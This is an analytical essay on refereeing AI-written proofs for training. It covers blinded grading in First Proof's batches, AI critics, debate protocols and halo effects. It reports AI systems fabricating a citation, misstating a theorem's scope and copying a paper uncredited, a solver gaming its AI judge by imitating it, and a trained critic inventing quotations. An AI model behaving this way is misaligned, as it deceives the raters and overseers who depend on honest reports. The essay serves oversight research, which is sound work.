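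The source of an AI system's work should be easier to hide. The developer can hold back a proof until referees have rated it, so there is no preprint for them to find, and the system has no earlier papers to cite. But referees could still recognize its style.

### First Proof's second batch

In June 2026, First Proof published the results of its second test, in which mathematicians refereed machine-written proofs without knowing which system had produced them. The first round had no formal grading. For the second, the organisers collected ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not published, each with a proof of at most eight pages (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Each problem came from a different area, ranging from computability theory to von Neumann algebras. The organisers had the contributors try the problems on several public AI models,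 and kept only those that the models did not solve.

They ran four systems themselves, with no human help and a limit of 24 hours. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three were harnesses, which are programs that call public models repeatedly and have them check or improve their answers. Academic teams built these three, one at ETH Zurich and Aarhus, one at UCLA and one at Princeton. The Zurich–Aarhus system gave no answer to one problem because of a technical failure, so there were 39 solutions to grade.

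Thirty referees, three for each problem, met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June. The problems' authors had suggested them as experts in the relevant fields. The organisers gave the solutions random animal names such as Ocelot, Badger and Marmot, and only the editors knew which system had produced each solution. According to Moskowitz, in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*, the people who ran the systems knew the referees only by letters, and the organisers did not publish the referees' names.

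The organisers also worried about the prestige of the people who set the problems. Gilbert, who helped develop the batch, describes in *First Proof, Second Proof* a struggle to keep the process anonymous, partly so that a well-known mathematician's involvement would not give extra prestige to a problem or an AI company. The final report does name the contributors.

Two or three referees reported on each solution. They gave most weight to correctness but also commented on novelty, exposition and citations. They could ask each other to clarify the mathematics, but had to reach their own judgments. They had to rate each solution as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or a reject. An error counted as minor if the referee would trust a specialist to correct it without a further check, and a correct and comprehensible solution could not be rated below minor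 revisions, however badly written. The editors then read the reports and gave each solution a single verdict. These are the totals for each verdict.

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich–Aarhus (nine solutions) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
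| Princeton | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |
| All | 5 | 12 | 3 | 19 | $9,116 |

The Princeton team reported technical faults that corrupted parts of its run, so its result may understate what the system could do. Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution in the top two categories. The most impressive solution was the Zurich–Aarhus system's proof about a stochastic differential equation, which used a new approach and proved a stronger intermediate result than the human authors had. No system made substantial progress on the metric geometry problem. Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, said the unsolved problems tended to be further from anything in the literature.

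Some verdicts were close. The referees debated whether one solution deserved rejection or major revisions, because it relied on an unproved "fact" that they thought was probably true. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* calls the line between passing and failing somewhat murky and puts the best system's score at six or seven out of ten.

### Faults that the referees kept finding

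The solutions tended to cover routine steps in great detail and the hardest one only briefly. One of ChatGPT's solutions, on a problem about matroids, was pleasant to read and covered easy material at length, but its crucial step was a vague paragraph that appealed to standard arguments and cited important works that had no bearing on the claim. A referee with little time may check the detailed part, find it sound and trust the rest.

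False citations could have the same effect. In the metric geometry problem, ChatGPT quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author, Larry Guth. The paper contains no such theorem, and all three referees noticed. In another solution, ChatGPT cited a real result but claimed that it held everywhere, when it held only almost everywhere (outside a set of measure zero). This removed the main difficulty of the problem, and the editors thought a non-expert would struggle to find the error.

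Several solutions used other people's work without credit. Three of the four solutions to a problem about triangulated strips followed a recent paper by Richard Schwartz on Möbius bands. One adapted parts of it line by line, including the labels B, T, D and H, without citing it. In all, referees flagged missing or wrong references in at least 23 of the 39 solutions.

None of this is evidence of gaming. The referees wrote their reports after the systems had finished, so their ratings could not have shaped the solutions, and it is not known whether the underlying models had learned from other mathematicians' ratings. But the faults do show where a system trained on ratings could gain if its raters were less careful than these referees. Abouzaid and colleagues also published the solutions with the referees' reports, which a developer could use as training data.

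The test cannot show how much the animal names helped, because no referees graded the same solutions with the systems' real names attached. It does show that blinded experts can catch serious errors, including some that other readers would have missed, though this is probably due more to their expertise than to the blinding.

### Style stays in the text

Giving a system an animal name hides its reputation, but the referee can still see everything else that might sway them. The raters in the experiments by Wen and colleagues were also blinded, and they still accepted more wrong outputs after the model was trained.

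A system's writing style can also undo the blinding. A referee in the second batch objected to the phrase "structurally mandates" in the Princeton system's solution to a topology problem. Referees of a different problem found that the same system had used "exactly", "strictly" and "mathematically identical" in unnatural places. With three referees for each problem and thirty in all, no referee was in a position to connect the two comments. In a training run, however, the same mathematicians might rate hundreds of outputs from one system and learn to recognise it, whatever animal name it was given.

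A system in training might also learn to write like a source that raters trust. On the topology problem, all four solutions were mathematically acceptable. Referees judged the two they described as most like a mathematician's work to be essentially flawless, and said the other two needed minor revisions. Those judgments may have been fair, since one of the weaker two used notation that most mathematicians would consider incorrect and the other was far too long. But if raters check less carefully when a proof reads like an experienced colleague's work, training will favour that style, which is easier to imitate than a colleague's care.

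### Mixing in human-written work

First Proof's referees knew that every solution came from a machine. Each of the ten human solutions had gone separately to one referee before the test. An organiser who also wanted to hide whether a proof came from a human or a machine could mix the two kinds together.

Mixing human and machine proofs would also show whether referees are biased, meaning that they reject sound proofs from one source more often than equally sound proofs from the other. Asking them to guess who wrote each proof would show whether the blinding had worked. If half the proofs are human, random guesses will be right about half the time, so a score well above that means something in the text reveals the source.

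Referees might have had several ways to tell the human proofs from the machine ones in the second batch. The human proofs were at most eight pages long, while the machine proofs could run to twelve. None of the systems drew figures for the problems on triangulated strips and topology, where mathematicians expect them. The organisers of a mixed test would need to match length and layout, and perhaps remove figures from human proofs even where the proofs are worse without them.

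The main drawback of blind refereeing is the expert time it takes. If half the proofs are human, half of the referees' reading produces no ratings of the system. Using only one human proof in five would reduce the extra reading, but a referee who assumed that every proof came from a machine would then be right 80% of the time, so the blinding would hide very little. The human proofs must also be new to the referees, and unpublished proofs of research-level results are hard to collect.

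Mixing also affects what the system learns in training. If referees prefer work that looks human, the system will learn to make its work look more human, and referees will get worse at telling AI work from human work. This improves the blinding, but it also removes odd wording that might have prompted them to recheck a step. A drop in the rate of correct guesses therefore doesn't show that the mathematics is getting better.

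### What blinding costs

Using animal names costs almost nothing, but blinding can make referees harder to recruit. In the finance experiment, 38.5% of the researchers invited with the laureate's name agreed to review the paper, compared with 30.7% of those who saw no name. At those rates, an editor who hides the name would need to send about a quarter more invitations to get the same number of reviewers. A developer that pays a standing panel would mostly avoid this problem.

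Hiding the author's name may also lead a referee to make more mistakes, because a careful author's past record is some evidence that a new proof is sound. This matters less for a system in training, since its record comes from an earlier version of the system and is little help in judging which of its current outputs is best.

Blind refereeing can also hide a referee's conflict of interest. A mathematician who consults for an AI company should not rate its system, but cannot withdraw without knowing whose system it is. At the computer science conference, 59 of the 121 reviewers who saw names declared a conflict, compared with 47 of the 121 who did not see names, although the difference was not statistically significant. To avoid this problem, referees usually declare their interests in advance to an editor who knows the sources and assigns the work accordingly. First Proof barred its problem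 contributors from working for AI companies from March to September 2026.

Attribution is the hardest thing to judge blind. Referees of the computability problem wrote that two solutions had a serious failing if the AI system was aware of earlier work by Turetsky that the solutions did not cite. The referees could not tell from the text alone whether it was. The system's logs might have shown this, but logs can also reveal which system it is. An editor could first collect blinded verdicts on the mathematics, then give the logs to someone else to compare what the system had read with what it cited.

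Such checks also need people who know the literature well, and those people may have a stake in it. One referee complained that the UCLA solution cited other papers on Möbius bands but not his own. Abouzaid and colleagues note that his identity is easy to deduce from the review. He was well placed to recognise the borrowed ideas, but he also had a personal interest in being credited for them.

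## Does it help to set referees or critics to look for faults?

Blinding changes what a referee knows about a proof's origin, but it does nothing about how hard the referee looks for errors. Adversarial refereeing, which is meant to make that search more thorough, can take several forms:

- An assigned critic. An editor asks one referee to argue that the proof fails, while the others judge it as usual.
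- A bounty. Anyone who finds a genuine error earns a payment.
- Planted errors. The organiser mixes in proofs with known errors and counts how many the referees catch.
- An AI critic. A model writes objections, and a person or another model decides whether they hold.
- Debate. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a judge who may know less than either of them picks a winner.

Most of the experiments below test AI critics and debate, often with AI judges. The case for the first three forms rests mainly on reasoning about incentives.

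### One broken step is enough

If one step of a proof fails, the proof fails as written, and a critic can often show this in a few lines, for example by pointing out that a lemma requires a finite group but the proof applies it to an infinite one. A judge can check that objection without reading the rest of a long proof. The author may be able to repair the step, and the theorem may still be true, but the objection is enough to withhold a high rating.

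Debate extends this to steps that are too complicated for the judge to check at once. In the original proposal by Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), one side breaks its argument into smaller claims, the other picks a claim to attack, and they repeat this until the judge can check what is left. If each round splits a claim into ten parts, three rounds narrow a thousand-step proof to a single step. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) summarises the theoretical result that, if both sides play optimally, a judge with limited time can correctly answer any question in PSPACE, a class of problems that a computer can solve with limited memory but may take extremely long to solve.

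Fault-finding also works for attribution, because a critic can produce the earlier paper that the author failed to cite. It mostly doesn't work for significance, because a critic can sometimes show that a result follows at once from a known theorem, but can't point to a line of the paper that proves other mathematicians will never find the result useful. A debate about significance therefore has no obvious end, and the judge has to decide based on which side argues better.

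### Experiments before 2025

According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), early work by Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024) showed that AI-written critiques help people find flaws in summaries and in AI-written code. But the critics also invented problems. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models were better critics, but that their outputs were harder to criticise.

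Debate has had more mixed results. Experiments in 2022 found that it did not help people answer questions about a long story, but one in 2023 found that it did. The later experiment had longer debates, let the judge ask questions and hid the story from the judge. Khan and colleagues (2024) also hid the text, and found that both human and AI judges became more accurate as the debaters became stronger. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested weak AI judges on tasks without hidden text, including mathematics, and found smaller and less consistent benefits.

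A mathematician judging a proof can see all of it, which resembles the less favourable setting. But when a proof is too long for anyone to have time to read, part of it is hidden in practice, and a critic who points to a particular page may help in the same way as a debater who quotes a hidden passage.

### Human judges

More recent studies compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer. Consultancy resembles ordinary training on ratings, because the rater hears only from the system that is rewarded for a high score.

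*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in all. The topics were scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. In the basic experiment, each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of a strong model, and chose again. The share of correct choices rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a lone advocate instead of a debate, there was no real change (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

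By design, about half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic, so debate did correct some mistakes. Still, 57.6% is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that rise, from 50.6% to 58.4%, could easily be due to chance.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a smaller benefit on disputed factual claims, including claims about COVID-19. Debate raised accuracy by 6.9% overall, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%.

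In many of these comparisons, the experimenters make the lone advocate defend the wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy look worse. In open consultancy, the advocate argues for whatever answer it thinks is right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested several ways of assisting human judges and found that none did better overall than open consultancy. It also reports that, in tests with human judges and a leading model as the advocate, no known published result had shown any such method beating open consultancy.

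The more relevant comparison for mathematics depends on how hard the problems are. When a system can usually solve them, open consultancy is the fairer baseline, and an adversary may add little. Fault-finding should help most on problems beyond the system's ability. Nearly every proof it submits for those is wrong, so the rater is in much the same position as someone listening to an advocate for the wrong side.

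### When an AI critic helps

Elasky and colleagues tested critics on programming problems and visual logic puzzles whose answers a program could check. A strong model proposed an answer and argued for it, another copy of it agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. They compared this setup with open consultancy using macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers.

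| Task | Stronger model and judge | Change in score with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

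In the three successful pairings, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. For training, this is more valuable than rejecting fewer correct answers, because accepting a wrong proof rewards flawed reasoning, while rejecting a sound one only withholds a reward. The penalties for wrong answers that First Proof adopted for its third batch also reflect this difference.

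The critic helped when it recognised wrong answers better than the judge did and the judge checked its claims. In one unsuccessful pairing, the judge did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. The judge had started to summarise the argument instead of testing the answer. A busy mathematician could likewise summarise a confident AI report without checking it.

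Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Elasky and colleagues add a mathematical setting in their rewritten account, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, and describe the condition differently: the judge must itself be above some level of ability. Either explanation would favour using expert mathematicians as judges, although a critic would have less to offer them.

The critic's first message produced nearly all of the benefit, and verdicts with and without further rounds agreed 94–99% of the time. If that holds for people, an organiser could give each referee one short critique instead of a long debate. But the AI system must be able to write a good critique. *QEDBENCH* found that AI judges were often too generous with university-level proofs. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, passed 90.2% of the proofs, while human experts passed 67.7%. A critic that was just as generous would miss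 many flaws.

### Training against a critic

These experiments tested judges on answers from systems that had not been trained to persuade them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems with a weaker AI model as the judge. The judge saw the solution and decided whether the final answer was right. In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, whose reward was higher when the judge favoured the solution less. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

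Without a critic, the system learned to game the judge by inserting text that imitated the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such text. Its rewards kept rising as its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak. The peak was also slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%. Training directly on correct answers reached 77.3%.

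The gain of about two points comes from comparing four training runs with a critic to three without. The difference later in training matters more, because a developer who has no answer key can't tell when to stop training.

The critic had to be trained alongside the solver, since a fixed critic did no better than no critic in early trials. Without a length limit, the critic learned to game the judge by writing longer and longer critiques, and it won almost every time. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. The standard instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often conceded. By the end it rarely did, because it was rewarded only for winning.

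A weaker judge, which could not reason at length, did worse. The critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, and the judge often accepted these falsehoods. Letting the solver reply improved the verdicts, even though the replies included accusations and words in capitals. So the finding that one critique is enough may not hold once the critic has learned through training to make false claims.

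The researchers also tried rewarding a critic for persuading the judge of the truth, whichever side that favoured. The critic improved slowly, although in a separate test the same model learned to tell right answers from wrong ones fairly well. This suggests that convincing a judge that a solution is wrong takes a different skill from knowing that it is wrong.

This is the closest of these experiments to training on mathematicians' ratings, but it uses an AI judge and counts only final answers, so a broken step in a solution with the right answer isn't treated as a fault. Kenton and colleagues note that this makes the judge's job harder, since finding a bad step doesn't settle whether the answer is right. A debate about whether a proof is valid might therefore work better than their results suggest.

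### Flaws that nobody can locate

Debate works poorly when both sides know an argument is wrong but neither can find the mistake. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with prime numbers.

Suppose a number is the product of two very large primes, and a dishonest debater claims that it is prime. A fast test shows that the claim is false, but it doesn't reveal the factors. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says of each range that it contains no factor. At least one of those ten statements is false, but no known method can find which in a reasonable time. The honest debater has to guess, and will probably attack a true statement and lose.

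A referee can face the same problem with a proof that implies something known to be false. Mathematical refereeing has a partial defence, because the author has to justify every step. The referee can ask for a proof that the ranges contain no factors, instead of having to find a factor. But an author can't write out every detail, and a referee who always demands this loses the reduction in work that debate was meant to provide. An earlier protocol, doubly-efficient debate, accepts the extra work and requires a complete argument that a human could check.

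Prover-estimator debate tries to keep the saving. It works as follows:

1. The prover makes a claim and divides it into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims being true, without having to say which one is false.
3. The prover picks one of them and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. They divide that claim in turn, and continue until a human can judge a very small one. The prover gains if it was right about the direction of the estimator's error, and gains more if the error was large.

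In the example, the estimator can assign each of the ten statements a 10% chance of being the single false one. The prover can't identify the false statement either, so it will probably pick a true one, which the estimator has already given a 90% chance of being true. That leaves little error to exploit, and if the prover repeats the trick, the next error will be only about 1%. A dishonest prover therefore gains little by hiding a flaw that it can't find itself.

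The guarantee assumes that the human judges the smallest claims correctly, that an honest prover can answer every smaller claim it uses, and that training reaches the equilibrium the theory describes. The number of claims per round must also be small, because the bound on the estimator's work includes a factor of 8 to the power of that number, which is over a billion for ten claims.

The remaining assumption, stability, is the hardest to reconcile with ordinary proofs. It requires that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims change the probability of the conclusion only slightly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. The majority verdict holds even if many of the studies are bad, and its probability changes by at most four times as much as each study's chance of being wrong, however many studies there are.

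A proof that needs all of its steps is much more fragile. With ten steps, each with a 1% chance of failing, the chance that the proof fails can be as high as 10%, and with a hundred steps it can reach 100%. By the paper's formulas, the protocol then saves nothing over checking the full argument. It would suit a claim with several independent lines of support better than one that rests on a single chain of lemmas. The protocol may reject a correct argument that is not stable enough.

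An earlier version of the theory defined stability incorrectly, which created an error in its main theorem. The last three authors found and fixed it. There is also little evidence about how the protocol performs in practice. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used the protocol to train a model with only a billion parameters on reading comprehension questions, and found that the two sides settled into uninformative or exploitative behaviour. This failure may be due more to the model's small size than to the protocol.

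### What a second veto gains and loses

Suppose that 30% of submitted proofs are flawed, which is close to the share that human experts failed in *QEDBENCH*. A referee looking for faults catches 60% of the flawed proofs but wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones. Out of 100 proofs, the referee accepts 12 of the 30 flawed ones and 63 of the 70 sound ones, so 12 of the 75 accepted proofs, or 16%, are flawed.

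If a second referee of the same quality also has a veto, a flawed proof has a 40% × 40% = 16% chance of getting through, and a sound one has a 90% × 90% = 81% chance. The table compares this rule with others.

| Rule | Flawed proofs accepted | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed share of accepted work | Sound work lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One referee | 12 | 63 | 16% | 10% |
| Two referees, each with a veto | 4.8 | 56.7 | 8% | 19% |
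| Three referees, each with a veto | 1.9 | 51.0 | 4% | 27% |
| Two referees, rejection only if both object | 19.2 | 69.3 | 22% | 1% |
| Two referees with vetoes, and an expert who checks objections | 6.1 | 67.3 | 8% | 4% |

The second veto halves the share of flawed work, but nearly doubles the loss of sound work. It also takes more expert time. Even if the second referee reads only what the first accepts, 100 proofs require 175 readings, and the number of readings per sound proof accepted rises from 1.6 to 3.1. All these figures assume that the referees err independently, and a second veto helps less if they tend to miss the same flaws.

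The last row shows the benefit of being able to check objections to a proof. It assumes that the expert restores 80% of the wrongly rejected proofs and mistakenly restores 5% of the flawed ones, so only about one more flawed proof is accepted. The expert has to check objections to 38 or 39 proofs, but doesn't have to read those proofs from the beginning. If the objections were about significance, the expert would have no specific error to check and could only add another opinion.

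A second veto becomes harder to justify as the system improves. In the example, it removes 7.2 more flawed proofs and 6.3 more sound ones. If only 10% of the submissions were flawed, it would remove 2.4 more flawed proofs and 8.1 more sound ones.

### Bounties and planted errors

With a bounty, the organiser pays only readers who find an error, so the payment must be large enough to cover the readings that find nothing. With the same figures, a reader finds an error in 18% of the proofs. If a careful reading takes $500 worth of an expert's time, the bounty must be about $2,800 for the reader to break even. If the share of flawed proofs falls to 5%, it must be about $16,700. Bounties therefore work best when errors are common, and they become expensive when errors are so rare that referees stop expecting them.

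An unclaimed bounty is also hard to interpret, because the proof may be sound or nobody may have read it. Planted errors can help, because a reader who reports one has evidently read that far. They also give referees a reason to stay alert when the system makes few mistakes.

Planted errors are mainly useful for measuring the detection rate, the 60% in the calculation above. If referees catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the estimated rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. A narrower margin requires more planted errors, and referees produce no ratings of the system while they read altered proofs.

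Planting the right kind of error is harder. Training favours errors that referees miss, but errors made by altering a sign or deleting a condition may be easier to find. Referees could then do well on the planted errors and still miss most of the system's own. An organiser could instead use errors that AI systems have made. Luong and colleagues published 1,000 graded solutions to olympiad problems, with roughly equal numbers rated correct, almost correct, partial and incorrect. But the grades reflect only errors that the graders noticed.

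The overlap between two referees' findings gives another estimate, without planted errors. If each referee finds 18 flawed proofs and about 11 are the same, the total number of flawed proofs is about 18 × 18 / 11, or 30. This again assumes that the referees err independently. If they tend to miss the same flaws, the estimate will be too low.

### Invented objections and unusual proofs

A person whose job is to find faults has a reason to report one even when the proof is sound. Kenton and colleagues saw this with their AI critic, which learned to object to ambiguities in a problem's wording. They report that in concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, the critic also won by making spurious objections. A human referee paid for each objection has a similar incentive.

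The obvious remedy is to penalise referees for objections that fail. But if the penalty is too high, they will keep quiet about steps they doubt but can't refute, and those may be the steps that most need a second look. An organiser could let referees mark a step as doubtful without penalty, and penalise only mistaken claims that a step is definitely wrong.

Rejecting unfamiliar proofs would harm training more than making random mistakes. Suppose that referees wrongly reject 10% of sound proofs that use standard methods, but 30% of those that use unusual ones. If either of two referees can veto a proof, 81% of the standard proofs survive and only 49% of the unusual ones. The system would learn to avoid unusual arguments even when they were correct. *QEDBENCH* told its graders to give full marks to any logically complete proof, even if it differed from the model solution. Requiring critics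 to name the step that fails would serve the same purpose, because they couldn't reject a proof just for being unfamiliar.

Honest critics can also mislead. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters can follow the rules and tell the truth while pursuing a hidden aim through what they disclose. A critic could dwell so long on a harmless slip in an early lemma that the judge has no time to check a doubtful step later. An organiser can limit this by asking critics to give their most serious objection first.

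Settling the disputes still usually takes an expert. An AI critic can write an objection in seconds that takes a mathematician an hour to dismiss. At that rate, answering one false objection to each of 100 proofs would take 100 hours of expert time. Some disputes are also about the rules rather than the mathematics, as with the unproved "fact" that First Proof's referees debated. Organisers can save some of that time by deciding in advance whether a missing justification counts as an error.

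## Can a result be rated apart from how it is written?

A referee looking for errors still has to read the author's prose, which can influence the verdict. Psychologists call this the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises the scores a person gives for others. Edward Thorndike named it in 1920, after finding that army officers who rated a soldier highly for physique also tended to rate him highly for intelligence and leadership. In mathematics, a clear and confident paper may score higher for correctness or significance than the same argument in clumsy prose.

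Careful writers are often careful mathematicians, so it can be reasonable to trust good prose when judging people. Training weakens that link because a language model can improve its prose without improving its proofs. If better prose raises every score, polishing the prose may be the easier way to earn reward.

### Scores and raters for each quality

First Proof's second batch gave each solution a single verdict, but Abouzaid and colleagues limited how far bad writing could lower it. A comprehensible, correct solution could not be rated below "minor revisions", however poor its exposition or citations. They set no upper limit for flawed solutions, so good prose could still raise the verdict on one, which is the more damaging error in training.

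The rule also let correct solutions pass despite poor attribution. The organisers wrote that a human who submitted some of the solutions about triangulated strips would have faced a plagiarism complaint. Referees also had to decide when writing was too poor to count as "comprehensible", at which point the rule no longer applied.

Separate scores preserve more information than a single verdict, even if the halo effect contaminates them. Suppose that correctness, c, and exposition, x, are independent, and that half of each leaks into the score for the other:

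correctness score = c + 0.5x

exposition score = x + 0.5c

If a developer rewards only the correctness score, each point of better prose still raises the reward by half a point. Subtracting half of the exposition score from the correctness score leaves 0.75c, which doesn't depend on the prose. The developer can't make this correction with a single overall score.

The correction makes the score noisier. If each score contains independent noise with a variance of 1, the corrected score, rescaled so that correctness counts in full, has a noise variance of 1.25 / 0.75², or about 2.2. The developer would need just over twice as many referees to bring the noise back to its original level. The developer also has to know the size of the leak. One way to measure it is to give some referees a well-written version of a proof and others a poorly written version of the same proof, then compare their scores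 for correctness.

Using a different rater for each quality keeps a person's rating of the exposition from affecting their score for something else. The prose can still sway the referee who checks correctness, because that referee still reads it. Separate raters also let the organiser choose people suited to each task. A specialist can check the proof, while a mathematician from a neighbouring field may be a better judge of whether the paper is clear. If checking takes ten hours and reading for exposition takes two, the extra rater adds 20% to the expert time.

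### First Proof's third batch

First Proof (2026) scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately in its third batch. It ran five systems on ten problems between 2 and 5 October, giving each system 24 hours and no human help. The problems came from fields ranging from geometry and topology to statistics and dynamics, and each had a known solution of at most 12 pages. Thirty expert reviewers met at Carnegie Mellon University on 8 and 9 October to grade the solutions without knowing which system had written them.

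Two or three referees assessed each solution. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that correctness scores ran from −1 to 1 and that a solution counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5. It also gives the totals for all five systems. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the models each system used.

| System | Models it used | Correct solutions out of ten |
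|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and four others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra alone | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3, with five problems unanswered |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

ProofCouncil, the Zurich–Aarhus system from the second batch, ran on newer models and cost $1,888, compared with $36 for Astra alone. A harness doesn't always help: MerLean also used Astra but solved three fewer problems than Astra did alone. Humanize was the only system built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It cost about $2,000, and every solution it submitted had major errors. Still, each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system.

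The organisers introduced negative scores to encourage systems to leave a problem unanswered, which scored zero, rather than submit a wrong solution. If a correct solution earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. If a wrong solution loses w points, the break-even chance is w / (1 + w), so for a 3-point penalty, it is 75%.

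Siege, which Anthropic provided, left five problems unanswered and got three of the other five right. On the simplified scale it would earn 3 − 2 = 1 point, while Astra, which answered all ten, would earn 7 − 3 = 4. Leaving problems unanswered raises a system's score only if it can judge its own chances well. In training, though, it also saves referees' time.

The published figures show that referees could judge correctness, exposition and citations separately, at least to some extent. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions had negative average scores for exposition. Since nine of its ten solutions were correct, at least two must have been correct but, in the referees' view, badly written. Referees judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions, so at least three of its seven correct solutions had inadequate citations. A very strong halo effect would have prevented such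 mixed verdicts.

A referee's impression of a solution's exposition could still have a weaker effect on the correctness score, or the reverse. First Proof has published the referee reports, so someone could check by comparing two correlations. The first is between a referee's own scores for correctness and exposition, and the second is between that referee's correctness score and a colleague's exposition score for the same solution. If the first were 0.6 and the second only 0.4, each referee's impression of one quality would probably be affecting the score for the other. The comparison should stay within each system, because a strong system may do everything better than a weak one. With at most 45 solutions, the result would be imprecise.

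This method would also miss a halo effect that referees share, because prose that impresses both of them raises both correlations. Detecting the effect requires an experiment that changes the writing and keeps the mathematics fixed, and the third batch did not include one.

Differences in the attribution scores may partly reflect access to the literature, because Astra, ProofCouncil and MerLean could search the web, whereas Siege and Humanize ran without web search. But ProofCouncil used Astra as a base model and both could search, yet ProofCouncil had adequate citations in seven solutions and Astra in four. Better checking around a model can apparently improve attribution without retraining it.

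As with the second batch, none of this is evidence of gaming.

### Judging the theorem without the proof

Someone who rates only significance may not need to see the paper. An editor could give them instead the theorem, the definitions it needs and a short account of what mathematicians knew before. The paper's prose then can't influence the rating, and the rater needs far less time than a referee who checks the proof.

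First Proof already collects something similar for its human solutions. Before the AI systems were tested on the second batch, problem contributors had to describe the novelty, strategy and difficulty of their work in a statement for a general audience of mathematicians. In training, a person other than the system's developer should write the summary. If the system writes its own, its prose can again influence the rating.

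Small differences in a theorem can matter a lot. In July 2026 an Anthropic mathematician announced a counterexample, found with Claude, to the Jacobian conjecture in every dimension above two. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, points out that experts mostly care about the two-dimensional case, which remains open. A rater who recognised only the conjecture's name might overrate the result. Liu also asks people not to solve a weak variant of a famous conjecture and claim major progress on the conjecture itself. A system rewarded for significance would have a reason to do this, and the main defence is an accurate summary.

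Hiding the proof from raters also hides any new methods it uses. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane. According to Liu, many mathematicians think the result worthy of a top journal because of its novel method, which came from algebraic number theory. A rater who saw only the statement would learn that the conjecture was false but nothing about the method. To address this, the editor could record a rating of the statement, then reveal a few lines about the method and ask for a second rating.

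### Putting every paper into the same prose

When the rater needs to see the argument, an editor or an AI model can first rewrite all submissions in one plain style. This removes confident adjectives, padding and many of the verbal habits that can reveal the author to a blinded rater.

A system's style can include which earlier results its proofs use, as well as how they are worded. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared AI proofs of propositions in Euclid with those in Heath's edition. The researchers recorded which earlier results each proof cited, then measured the overlap between two proofs as the number of results cited by both divided by the number cited by either. The AI proofs had robust similarities to one another, even when the comparison ignored their prose. A rewriter who changed only the wording would leave such habits in place, and changing which results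 a proof uses would change the mathematics.

The greater danger is that the rewriter improves or damages the proof without anyone noticing. Suppose 30 of 100 proofs are flawed, and rewriting repairs 20% of the flawed ones and introduces an error into 5% of the sound ones. A perfect referee who sees only the rewritten versions then accepts six proofs that were wrong as submitted and rejects three or four that were right, so nearly one rating in ten is incorrect for the proof the system wrote.

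Training could make this worse, because the system gains nothing by filling the kinds of gap that the rewriter reliably fills, and it may learn to leave the hard step to the rewriter. An organiser can reduce this risk by having a specialist check the original for correctness and using the rewritten version only to judge significance. The rewriter should mark gaps instead of repairing them, and list every change that affects the mathematics.

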